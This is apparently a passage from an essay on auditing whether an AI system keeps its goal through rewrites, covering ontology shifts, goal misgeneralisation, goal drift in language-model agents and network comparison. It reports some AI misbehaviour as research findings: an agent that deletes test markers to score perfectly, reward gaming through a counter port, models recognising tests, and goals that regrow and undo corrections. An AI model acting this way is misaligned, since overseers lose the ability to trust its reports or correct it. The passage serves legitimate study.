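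The most important disagreement is between reference and function, because reference reflects what version A counted and function reflects why anyone wanted it counted. The owner can settle this, and an auditor should ask them before version B buys either factory. Giving each rule a probability, as Bostrom's agent with the envelope would, can only partly replace asking the owner, because the answer again depends on how each rule's scores are scaled. With the scores in the first table, Y is the better choice when the probability that only rigid clips count is above 60 per cent. If we rescale the second rule so that old batches have the same total under both rules, the threshold falls to about 51 per cent.

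### Newton's "mass"

Newtonian physics has one quantity called mass, and special relativity can define two. Proper mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass is proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the proper mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion. Newtonian mass doesn't depend on speed, like proper mass, but it also gives momentum when multiplied by velocity, which in relativity is exactly true only of relativistic mass.

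Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a Newtonian's word "mass" partially referred to both quantities but did not determinately refer to either. One natural extension is to call a statement true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and unsettled otherwise.

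Similarly, version A's "clip" may have partially referred to rigid clips and partially to clips of both kinds. By version A's standard, 100 clips from the old process are then better than 70, but whether X is better than Y is unsettled. This seems a better description than saying that version A had one of the two goals all along. The analogy is limited because physicists can keep both quantities under different names and use whichever one an equation needs, while an agent that has to buy one factory can't maximise both counts.

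Philosophers disagree about how common such indeterminacy is. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. On this view, it would not normally matter whether holding paper is part of the definition of a clip. The factory is an exception because the two definitions always picked out different objects, even though version A's choices were the same under either one.

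Mass may also be a poor test case. In *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, Delhôtel argues that focusing on mass leaves the relation between Newtonian mechanics and relativity unsettled. He thinks relativistic mass comes from an unnecessary reading of certain formulae, but he also denies that rest mass in relativity is simply Newton's mass.

Thomas Kuhn held that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common language into which both can be fully translated. He accepted that skilled translators could do useful work, but he ruled out a manual for mechanically replacing each expression with another that preserves truth. De Blanc's φ is close to such a manual. If Kuhn is right, some changes of model may have no good φ, yet a program that minimizes mismatch will still produce a φ. An auditor should therefore check how large the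 remaining mismatch is.

### Diamonds and carbon-14

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site founded by Yudkowsky, uses the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The page describes two difficulties with specifying this goal, even though it seems easy to define. The designers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's model. AIXI, for example, uses arbitrary programs to predict its sensor data, and no general rule exists for extracting the number of diamonds from such a program.

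If the designers instead allow only models of a world made of classical atoms, so that the agent can always count the diamonds, no simple model will fit the results of quantum experiments. The agent's best remaining explanation will be that a vast computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on ours.

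A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, and according to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for it. Any formula would also have to handle borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent must decide whether diamonds made of it count. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* settles this in advance by allowing any number of neutrons, but a designer who didn't know about neutrons could not have done so.

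One proposal is to restrict the agent to models that people can inspect to find categories such as diamond. Another is to define diamonds as whatever causes certain labelled pictures. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, though it may then need to work out what counts as a programmer in its new model. According to Arbital, these problems will probably arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause them.

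A commenter on the page objects that the problem comes from writing the goal directly into one model. An agent that learned what "programmer" meant from its perceptions could use the same method again under a new theory. This is a good reason not to define goals by hand in terms of atoms. But the method wouldn't determine which factory to choose if every example the agent learned from came from batches with the old mix, and both kinds were labelled "clips".

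Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of different difficulty. The easiest are those where a bridge law connects the old category to a new one, as with heat and molecular motion. Cases where several lower-level kinds realise one higher-level kind, as different brain states may realise pain, are harder, and the clips resemble these. The hardest cases involve incommensurable theories, where he thinks the agent needs to understand the theories themselves. He treats changes of context separately, such as when an agent that improves the economy of one city learns how large the universe is.

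Pärnpuu suggests that when the context changes, the agent should simulate its work under both models and keep the one with the better success rate. He recognises that this works only if the measure of success stays the same, and that an agent may not be able to tell whether it has. In the factory, a machine that chose its scoring rule this way would favour counting both kinds, because it could then report 100 clips. Petersen similarly warns of a fine line between learning categories that help to achieve a goal and learning ones that make it look achieved.

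### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should keep valuing it as the whole those parts make up. For example, someone who values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should not conclude that warmth is an illusion.

Arbital presents this rule as a recommendation about how to change one's values. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that came to value moving particles, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer either. The rule therefore gives no assurance that a machine will rescue its goal unless somebody has built it to do so.

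The default is less clear when one category splits into two. Arbital gives the example of people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and fireplaces as one thing, then learned that the two were physically different. They might keep valuing both, or the discovery might change how they felt about one. For the clips, the default would be to count both kinds.

But Arbital makes an exception for explicit theories based on a factual mistake. Suppose people had decided that they valued caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought made up heat. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could go back to their original liking for warmth instead of looking for whatever most resembles the fluid. If the owner wrote "score 1 for each clip" because he wrongly believed that every clip would hold paper, the same reasoning favours counting only rigid clips. The auditor could therefore ask what the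 owner would have written if he had always known about the flimsy ones.

### Concepts that survive translation

A translation between models can be exact and still leave this choice open. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, which calculates the features in one model as weighted sums of those in another. For the factory, the translation is clips = rigid clips + flimsy clips. It recovers version A's count exactly, so a score of 1 per clip becomes 1 per rigid clip and 1 per flimsy clip. No translation of version A's count could give the other rule, because that count is the same for 100 rigid clips as for 100 flimsy ones.

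Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's, whatever those are. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable, or latent. A latent must mediate between the parts, so that once an agent knows its value, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. A latent is natural if it is also redundant, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural for two separate regions of the gas, because measuring either region reveals it and, once it is known, the detailed states of the two regions are nearly independent.

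Wentworth and Lorell prove that version A has the guarantee if and only if its latent is natural:

1. Suppose version A's latent is natural. Both parts then carry all the information about it.
2. Any information that the two parts share must pass through version B's latent, because that latent mediates. So version B's latent determines version A's.
3. Conversely, suppose version A has the guarantee. Version B could use the first part itself as its latent, or the second, since each trivially mediates.
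4. The guarantee covers these choices too, so each part alone must determine version A's latent, which makes it redundant.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median result, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

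Whether "clip" is natural depends on which observations we compare. Suppose they are photographs of an object from two sides, each showing whether it has the shape of a clip but nothing else relevant. "Clip" is then natural, and version B's finer categories determine it, since every clip is either rigid or flimsy. Now suppose the observations are bending tests at each end of the object, which rigid clips always pass and everything else always fails. Among clips from the old process, 70 per cent would pass both tests, but if the results were independent, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent would. "Clip" therefore does not mediate between the tests, and the guarantee fails. The natural latent in this case is whether the object is a rigid clip.

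The theorem doesn't determine which concepts a goal should use. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents don't always exist. And the theorem applies only if the agents make the same predictions about the two parts in question, though they can disagree about other things. Their predictions may differ if version B adopted its new model because the old one predicted those parts badly.

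Approximate translation poses a further problem for goals because it limits only the average uncertainty, weighted by how common each case is now. If one clip in a thousand is flimsy, knowing that something is a clip leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether it is rigid, so by this measure "clip" and "rigid clip" are almost interchangeable. If version B switched to flimsy clips because they were cheaper, that average would no longer hold.

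## Judging a trained system by its behaviour

Suppose version A is a trained neural network. Nobody wrote its goal down, so an auditor has no function to rescale and no formula to prove anything about. The company may have told the machine to make as many usable paperclips as possible, but that instruction is only one of its inputs, and the machine may not follow it. Before the auditor can infer a goal from the machine's behaviour, somebody has to decide which part of the machine could have a goal.

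### What might have the goal

Suppose version A runs on a language model, a network that a developer trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to give useful answers. There are at least four candidates:

- The model's weights. The same weights might run the paperclip factory and a tax advice line, so any goal they have is probably more general than making paperclips.
- The prompted model, meaning the weights together with the company's standing instructions.
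- The character that the model plays. The instructions might tell it to write as Clara, a factory manager who loves paperclips.
- The whole agent, including its tools, its stored notes and the record of what it has done so far.

Whether the goal survived a rewrite can depend on the candidate:

| What the rewrite changes | Weights | Prompted model | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions now ask for thumbtacks | Same goal | New goal | Probably a new goal |
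| A stored note now says that flimsy clips count, which version A had denied | Same goal | Same goal | New goal |
| Another model takes over the instructions, notes and tools, and runs the factory just as before | Perhaps a new goal | Same goal, as far as anyone can tell | Same goal, as far as anyone can tell |

The character a system writes as can change even if the factory it runs produces exactly the same clips. If the old version writes as Clara, who values making paperclips for its own sake, and the new version writes as Tom, who finds paperclips dull and makes them only because the company wants them, then making paperclips has changed from a final goal to an instrumental one.

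Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, observes that a language model given a goal in its prompt could just as easily follow a prompt with the opposite goal, unless some guardrail prevents it. This is a good reason not to look for the paperclip goal in the weights alone. An auditor should normally judge the whole agent, including its prompt, because that is what runs the factory. But if the company plans to use the weights elsewhere, or lets the agent rewrite its own instructions, the auditor should also test how the model behaves under different instructions.

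### Whether behaviour is enough

On an interpretationist view, behaviour is all the evidence an auditor needs, provided the tests cover enough situations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that having beliefs, desires and intentions requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations. Whether models have the dispositions depends mainly on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form rich plans of action, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

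Behaviour that seems to show a goal may have another explanation, such as the model's reliance on memorised examples and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this as a general argument that models don't represent the world, but a shortcut could still explain a particular action. If version A orders wire every Monday, it may be pursuing paperclips or just copying the earlier orders in its record. To tell which, the auditor could fill the warehouse with wire over the weekend. If version A still orders more, copying is probably the better explanation.

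The stability requirement also means that version A may never have had a definite goal. Suppose it makes paperclips when the owner writes "produce" and thumbtacks when he writes "manufacture". No simple goal explains both, so it may be impossible to say whether version B has kept version A's goal. The auditor should therefore check version A for consistency before comparing it with version B.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how to measure this in small networks. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, using reinforcement learning, in which a system gets rewards for reaching a goal. Each training maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross, so the agents never had to choose between two. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276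 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

If an agent has stable preferences, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices. Brown and Young assume that only the difference between two scores matters:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Suppose a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a diamond 0. The agent should then choose the cross over the ring 73 per cent of the time, the ring over the diamond 73 per cent, and the cross over the diamond 88 per cent. An agent that usually preferred the diamond to the cross would not fit this pattern. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. An auditor could run the same check on version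 A with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks.

### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measurement of this kind is objective. They mainly criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it maximises that function. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze scores high for the goal of getting cheese, while one that wanders at random scores low.

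Rajcic and Søgaard first look for cases where the definition gives odd results. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another, so a mouse that wants cheese may act just like one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero when a system can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also describe a maze in which a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

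These cases are a good reason to choose tests carefully. Watching a mouse in a maze can show whether it wants cheese only if the maze contains cheese. Similarly, we can't learn whether version B would count flimsy clips by watching it in a factory whose wire is too thick to make them.

The definition may also fail to separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method, proposed by Tom Everitt and others in 2025, that first measures a system's abilities in controlled conditions and then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities. Suppose version A could make 1,000 clips a day and made 900, while version B can make 600 and makes 570. Output has fallen by more than a third, but this is weak evidence of a new goal because version B uses 95 per cent of its capacity, while version A used 90 per cent.

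Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might or might not want cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow. For any goal, we can describe another with one extra condition, and everything the mouse has done so far may fit both. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we can measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that Dennett's view allows several interpretations to be equally good if each predicts well in its own context.

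Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that behaviour rarely identifies one exact goal, and Petersen's questions about paperclips raise a similar difficulty. But an auditor mainly needs to compare versions. If version A always rejected flimsy clips and version B always packs them, that difference exists whatever model the auditor uses to describe them. The choice of model matters for deciding whether the difference comes from a goal, a belief or an ability. It also matters when no difference appears, because two versions with the same score under one model might differ under a finer one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

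An agent's goal is also harder to infer from its behaviour when it interacts with other agents. In another of their examples, two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become intractable. Version B might likewise stop buying wire as a bluff, to get a supplier to lower its price. An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the machine when it has nobody to bluff.

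Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals without looking at behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that too many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, though they admit the classifier's limits might explain the failure. For these two tasks, behaviour would probably have been a better guide. The tasks used different data, so running each network on samples from both should usually have revealed which one it had learned.

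### Two goals that agree throughout training

Behavioural tests can fail to distinguish two goals that lead to the same action in every situation the testers try. In goal misgeneralisation, for example, a system learns a goal that earns the intended reward during training, then competently pursues it in new situations where its designers wanted something else.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still run skilfully to the end while missing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment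 with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it.

More training of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023) followed the original design and trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right. None of these levels separated the two goals, so an auditor could watch the agent succeed on all of them and still not know which goal it had.

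Even moving the coin leaves the test imperfect. An agent whose only goal is to go right may collect coins that happen to lie in its path, and *CoinRun* suggests that a trained agent may collect more of them just because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A better test would put the coin where the agent must take a detour to reach it.

Later work has mostly tried to prevent the problem by varying the training. In the 2021 experiments, misgeneralisation became less likely as the researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In the 2022 replication, surprisingly little variety was enough. When the coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* instead reports that an agent generalised correctly when it continued learning in the new levels without any information about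 rewards.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a few varied levels may not be enough. Standard training optimises for average reward. Suppose a coin is worth 1 point and lies at the right-hand end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right misses only the other coin and averages 0.999 points, so training could end very near the optimum with an agent that has the wrong goal.

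The proposed alternative is to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible agent would. Running right has a regret of 0 in 999 levels and 1 in the last, so this kind of training has to address the last level. The paper proves that misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the greatest expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory recommends.

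The same reasoning applies to choosing tests. If an auditor suspects that version B has the goal of filling a camera's view with paperclips, the auditor will learn more from one trial with a photograph of paperclips than from a thousand ordinary days of production.

### Training on a second goal

Brown and Young found that an agent's earlier goal can persist through further training, which is one way a system might modify its own weights. Most of their 108 agents went through two training stages of 3 million steps each, usually with a different goal object in each stage. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal object lacked them.

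The two goals also interacted. If both objects had the same colour, the agent came to value that colour more, and it valued the second object's shape much less than it otherwise would have. Changing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. In general, shape influenced an agent's choices more than colour did.

If a factory's machine learned in the same way, a version trained on steel paperclips and then on steel thumbtacks might have a strong preference for steel, a weaker one for thumbtacks and some remaining preference for paperclips. It would perform well in any test that offered only thumbtacks. To discover the older preference, an auditor would have to offer it a choice between thumbtacks and paperclips, or between brass thumbtacks and steel paperclips.

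Brown and Young also built a model that uses only a few variables to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, and they report that it works well. A training record is therefore useful evidence of what a system will do, as well as of which earlier system it came from. However, their agents were small networks that distinguished objects by colour and shape, so the results may not apply to language models.

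### Drift in language-model agents

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights and instructions stay the same. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured such changes, which they call goal drift. Like interpretationists, they appeal to Dennett and make no claims about what happens inside the agents. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in.

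In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but no direct instruction to change its goal. In another, it was instructed to pursue the competing goal temporarily as a means to its main goal, and to switch back when the fund reached a certain size. Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measured whether it failed to sell unsuitable stocks after the temporary goal ended.

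When the instructions only stated a goal, the four models' scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions added that the stated goal was its only goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after as few as 16 steps with a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

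Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes of the drift. Replacing the agent's history with filler text of the same length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. But when they replaced each of the agent's past replies with the same meaningless sentence, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own history, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

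Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before another model took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

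The result is a real example of a case where the verdict depends on whether the goal is attributed to the prompted model or to the agent, including its memory. The weights and instructions were the same in both experiments, so the prompted model hadn't changed, but the agent with the inherited record acted differently. The same problem could arise after a rewrite, since version B might pass every test with an empty memory and then go wrong when it takes over version A's notes.

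In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then edited the original instructions to ask for low emissions and ran the model for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering also adapted well. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt it. For systems like these two, reading the current instructions would be a poor way to find out what they were doing.

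Some departures in these experiments are weak evidence of a new goal. In some runs, models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the models were instructed to use the whole budget. But GPT-5-mini often fell short under vaguer instructions and consistently succeeded when the instructions explicitly covered existing stocks. It may have misunderstood what the goal required, in which case clearer instructions are enough to correct it.

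Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models had instructions to put insured patients first but received messages pressing them to prioritise the most seriously ill. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from a drifting agent under pressure. An auditor therefore can't apply a drift rate from the stock market to a paperclip factory. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may rank differently.

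### Agents that change their own code

The agents in these experiments changed their records but not their programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, edits the code of a coding agent but does not change the underlying language model. It tests each new version on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's machine needs a proof before it makes a change. A higher score shows that a version is better at programming but gives little evidence about its goal.

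An auditor should also keep tests out of the system's reach. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the system from falsely claiming to have used its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

Goertzel proposes a test of goals themselves and distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A system stores a goal if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system. Stability, the aim of his earlier metagoal, requires only that the goal survive the system's deliberate changes. The system possesses the goal if, after someone deleted the statement, its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would rebuild an equivalent goal that again controlled its behaviour.

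To measure possession, an engineer would copy the system into an isolated environment and damage the copy. She might delete the statement of the goal, erase the memories that support it or cut its links to action. She would then record how quickly the old behaviour returned. Goertzel uses the term "regenerative depth" for the amount of damage that a goal can survive. She could check a measured depth by using it to predict recovery from kinds of damage she had not yet tried.

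He also uses a dial to explain when many small changes add up. Zero means the system has the goal securely, and higher readings mean more damage. Suppose each self-modification adds at most 4 points and repair halves the reading before the next one. The readings after each change are at most 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, and never reach 8. If repair instead removes only 3 points each time, the reading can rise by a point with every change until the goal is gone, even though no single change looks serious.

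Goertzel believes his team's OmegaClaw agents, which combine language models with a structured memory, can possess goals in this sense, but he reports no measurements and says the experiments are still to come. Even good results would leave two questions open for an auditor. A goal that grows back is robust, but version B could have acquired it during the rewrite. And as a commenter on his post points out, a system that treats every departure from its goal as damage might also undo a correction.

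One part of Goertzel's proposal could help even without a full theory. Goertzel suggests checking whether different ways of repairing a system lead to the same goal, because a system that could rebuild two different goals after the same damage never had one definite goal. If a copy of version A lost its rule about flimsy clips, it might rebuild the rule from its production records or from the owner's letters. If the two sources gave different rules, version A's goal was less settled than it appeared from its behaviour.

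### Comparing version B with version A

When the two versions behave differently, the auditor still has to find out why. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel plans to compare each new version of his agents with its parent under matched conditions, though his team had not yet built the tests. The tests are mainly about ability. One method that also suits goals is to start all the variants from the same saved state and give them the same sequence of experiences. Any consistent difference is then more likely to come from the rewrite than from what happened to each version afterwards.

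The other is to replace one component with one that always gives the right answer. If an agent does badly in a maze, the tester gives it a perfect map. If the agent then finds its way, the problem was its own map, and if it doesn't, the problem is probably its planning. In the factory, an auditor could tell version B which clips will snap on first use. If version B stops packing them, it had a false belief about its clips. If it understands the information and packs them anyway, a difference in goals is more likely.

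The auditor should also predict how each possible change of goal would affect behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that modifying a goal systematically changes some behaviour and preserves the rest. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon, and then also wants to avoid injury, will still go on practice runs but will lengthen them gradually. If version B has refined its goal to count only sturdy clips, it should reject more clips and perhaps buy thicker wire, but still try to make as many sturdy clips as it can. If it also stopped caring how many it made, refinement would be a poor explanation.

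Predictions need particular care after a merger, because blending two patterns of behaviour is different from giving a system both goals and letting it plan. In another example from the paper, a rat sometimes wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. Blending what it does in each case is not the same as having it plan a way to reach all three cheeses. Similarly, a machine that combined the habits of a paperclip factory and a thumbtack factory might do neither job well, even though a machine with both goals would divide the wire sensibly between them. An auditor who saw the poor results shouldn't conclude that the machine had lost both goals.

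### How many test runs are enough

Suppose version B goes through 300 test runs and never departs from version A's goal. If its true rate of departure were p, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no departures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.049. A rate above 1 per cent would therefore produce no departures less than 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For n runs without a departure, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

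A limit of 1 per cent would still allow up to 100 departures a day if version B makes 10,000 similar decisions a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A single departure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in 240 runs by Arike and colleagues. Those runs covered several conditions, with 20 random seeds for each, so the rate of drift in any one condition could still be as high as 14 per cent. If they had been independent runs of a single test, the limit would be about 1.2 per cent. The same model's purchases did drift when it continued a record that GPT-4o mini had produced, a situation for which the original runs gave no limit.

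For the same reason, an auditor should count runs separately for each kind of situation that matters, such as an inherited memory, a new supplier or a counter with an open port. All this evidence is weaker if the system can recognise tests, as Menon and colleagues saw in some of their transcripts.

Version B's own actions may also change the situations it encounters. A machine whose goal is a high counter reading could behave perfectly in 300 runs with the port closed, then spend its first week in the factory trying to open the port. Random samples of ordinary working days would greatly underestimate how often that machine would reach the one situation where its goal differs from version A's. The auditor should therefore include runs that begin with the port open, and others that give the machine a chance to open it.

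## Judging a trained system by its internal representations

A machine whose goal is a high counter reading may act exactly like one whose goal is paperclips until it finds the port open. An auditor who could find the internal states that guide each network's choices would not have to wait for that. But any machine in the factory probably has some state that becomes active around paperclips, so the auditor also has to show that the state represents a particular outcome and steers the machine towards it, and then match it with a state in the other version.

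### What a state is about

A frog snaps out its tongue when a small dark patch crosses its field of vision, even if the patch is a tiny metal ball. Petersen uses this familiar example to ask what the state in the frog's brain was about. The frog made a mistake if the state was about a fly, an insect or food, but it was right and took a reasonable chance if the state was about a small dark flying thing or a spot on the retina. A complete map of the frog's neurons would not by itself settle the question, because all these candidates are causes or effects in the same chain of events.

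The same problem arises for the agent that learned from a reward whenever its camera showed a large pile of paperclips. Its reward signal might be about paperclips, images of them, or the camera's data stream.

Petersen is increasingly sympathetic to Dennett, who doubts that such questions have exact answers and doesn't think this is a serious problem. Richer links to the world still rule out some answers. If the frog snapped only when an infrared sensor also responded, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain its behaviour, and "dark, warm moving spot" would do better. Smell, hearing and a memory for things not worth catching would narrow the content further. If the frog left for another field when metal balls outnumbered flies, it would be more plausible that it was looking for flies.

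Petersen suggests doing the same with rewards. An agent could get rewards for the feel of wire passing through its intake and the tinkle of clips landing on the pile, as well as for the image. Its goal would then more plausibly be to make paperclips, since making them is the ordinary way to get all three rewards. He thinks evolution did something similar by rewarding people for eating, having sex and caring for their young. But people have found ways to enjoy some of these rewards without reproducing, so the method is not very reliable.

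The goal might be only the combination of image, feel and sound, in which case a photograph, a loop of wire and a loudspeaker would satisfy it. In a footnote, Petersen credits Fred Dretske with the point that we can always describe the content as a list of signals if the list is fixed, but not if the system can keep learning new ways to detect the thing. An auditor could test for this by putting a scale under the bin and letting version B learn how weight relates to clips. If version B later checks the scale, concludes there are no clips and ignores the loudspeaker, its goal is not the original list. But clips that snap at first use might look, feel, sound and weigh the same as any others, so none of these signals would settle whether the goal includes them.

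If a system's links to the world help determine what its representations are about, removing a link could also make its goal less definite. For example, version B might keep all of version A's weights but lose its microphone, and we would then have one less reason to say that its goal concerns clips.

Rajcic and Søgaard think a search inside the network might not find a goal. A mouse could be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. They also cite work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode their progress through a task. From this they conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. This is a good reason not to treat a failed search as evidence that the machine has no goal. It is a weaker objection to comparing versions of the machine, because an auditor can look for changes in whatever steers it without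 first deciding whether to call that a goal.

### Comparing networks by position and by distance

The older debate about comparing networks started from Churchland's proposal that concepts are regions in an activation space. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) explains how the proposal developed. An activation space has one axis for each unit in a layer, so the layer's response to an input is a point in that space. In one network that recognised faces, the points for faces lay in one region and the points for other scenes in another. The face region was divided into male and female regions, and points halfway between the typical male and typical female points belonged to faces of ambiguous gender. In some of Churchland's early examples, each axis stood for a property, and a point's content depended on its position along every axis.

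Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within a common space. The problem is easy to see in networks. If version A has 300 units in a layer and version B has 500, there is no obvious way to pair them. Even with equal numbers, the tenth unit in one network may do nothing like the tenth unit in the other. Pairing units by their meanings would require a test of sameness of meaning, which Churchland's proposal was supposed to replace.

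In 1998 Churchland revised his account so that only relative positions matter. He took the typical point for each category and joined these points with lines to make a solid, such as a triangle for three categories. Two networks then have similar concepts if their solids have similar shapes, wherever the solids lie. His formula compares each line with its counterpart:

similarity = 1 − average of (difference between the two lengths ÷ sum of the two lengths)

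Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied to Fodor and Lepore with a related method. They measure the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and nobody has to know what any unit means. For three objects, the distances might be:

| | Paperclip to staple | Paperclip to thumbtack | Staple to thumbtack |
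|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Version B | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The correlation is 1, because every distance has doubled. Churchland's formula gives 0.67, because it also counts differences in size. Correlation seems better here, because a network still does exactly what it did before if its activations all double and the next layer halves its weights to compensate.

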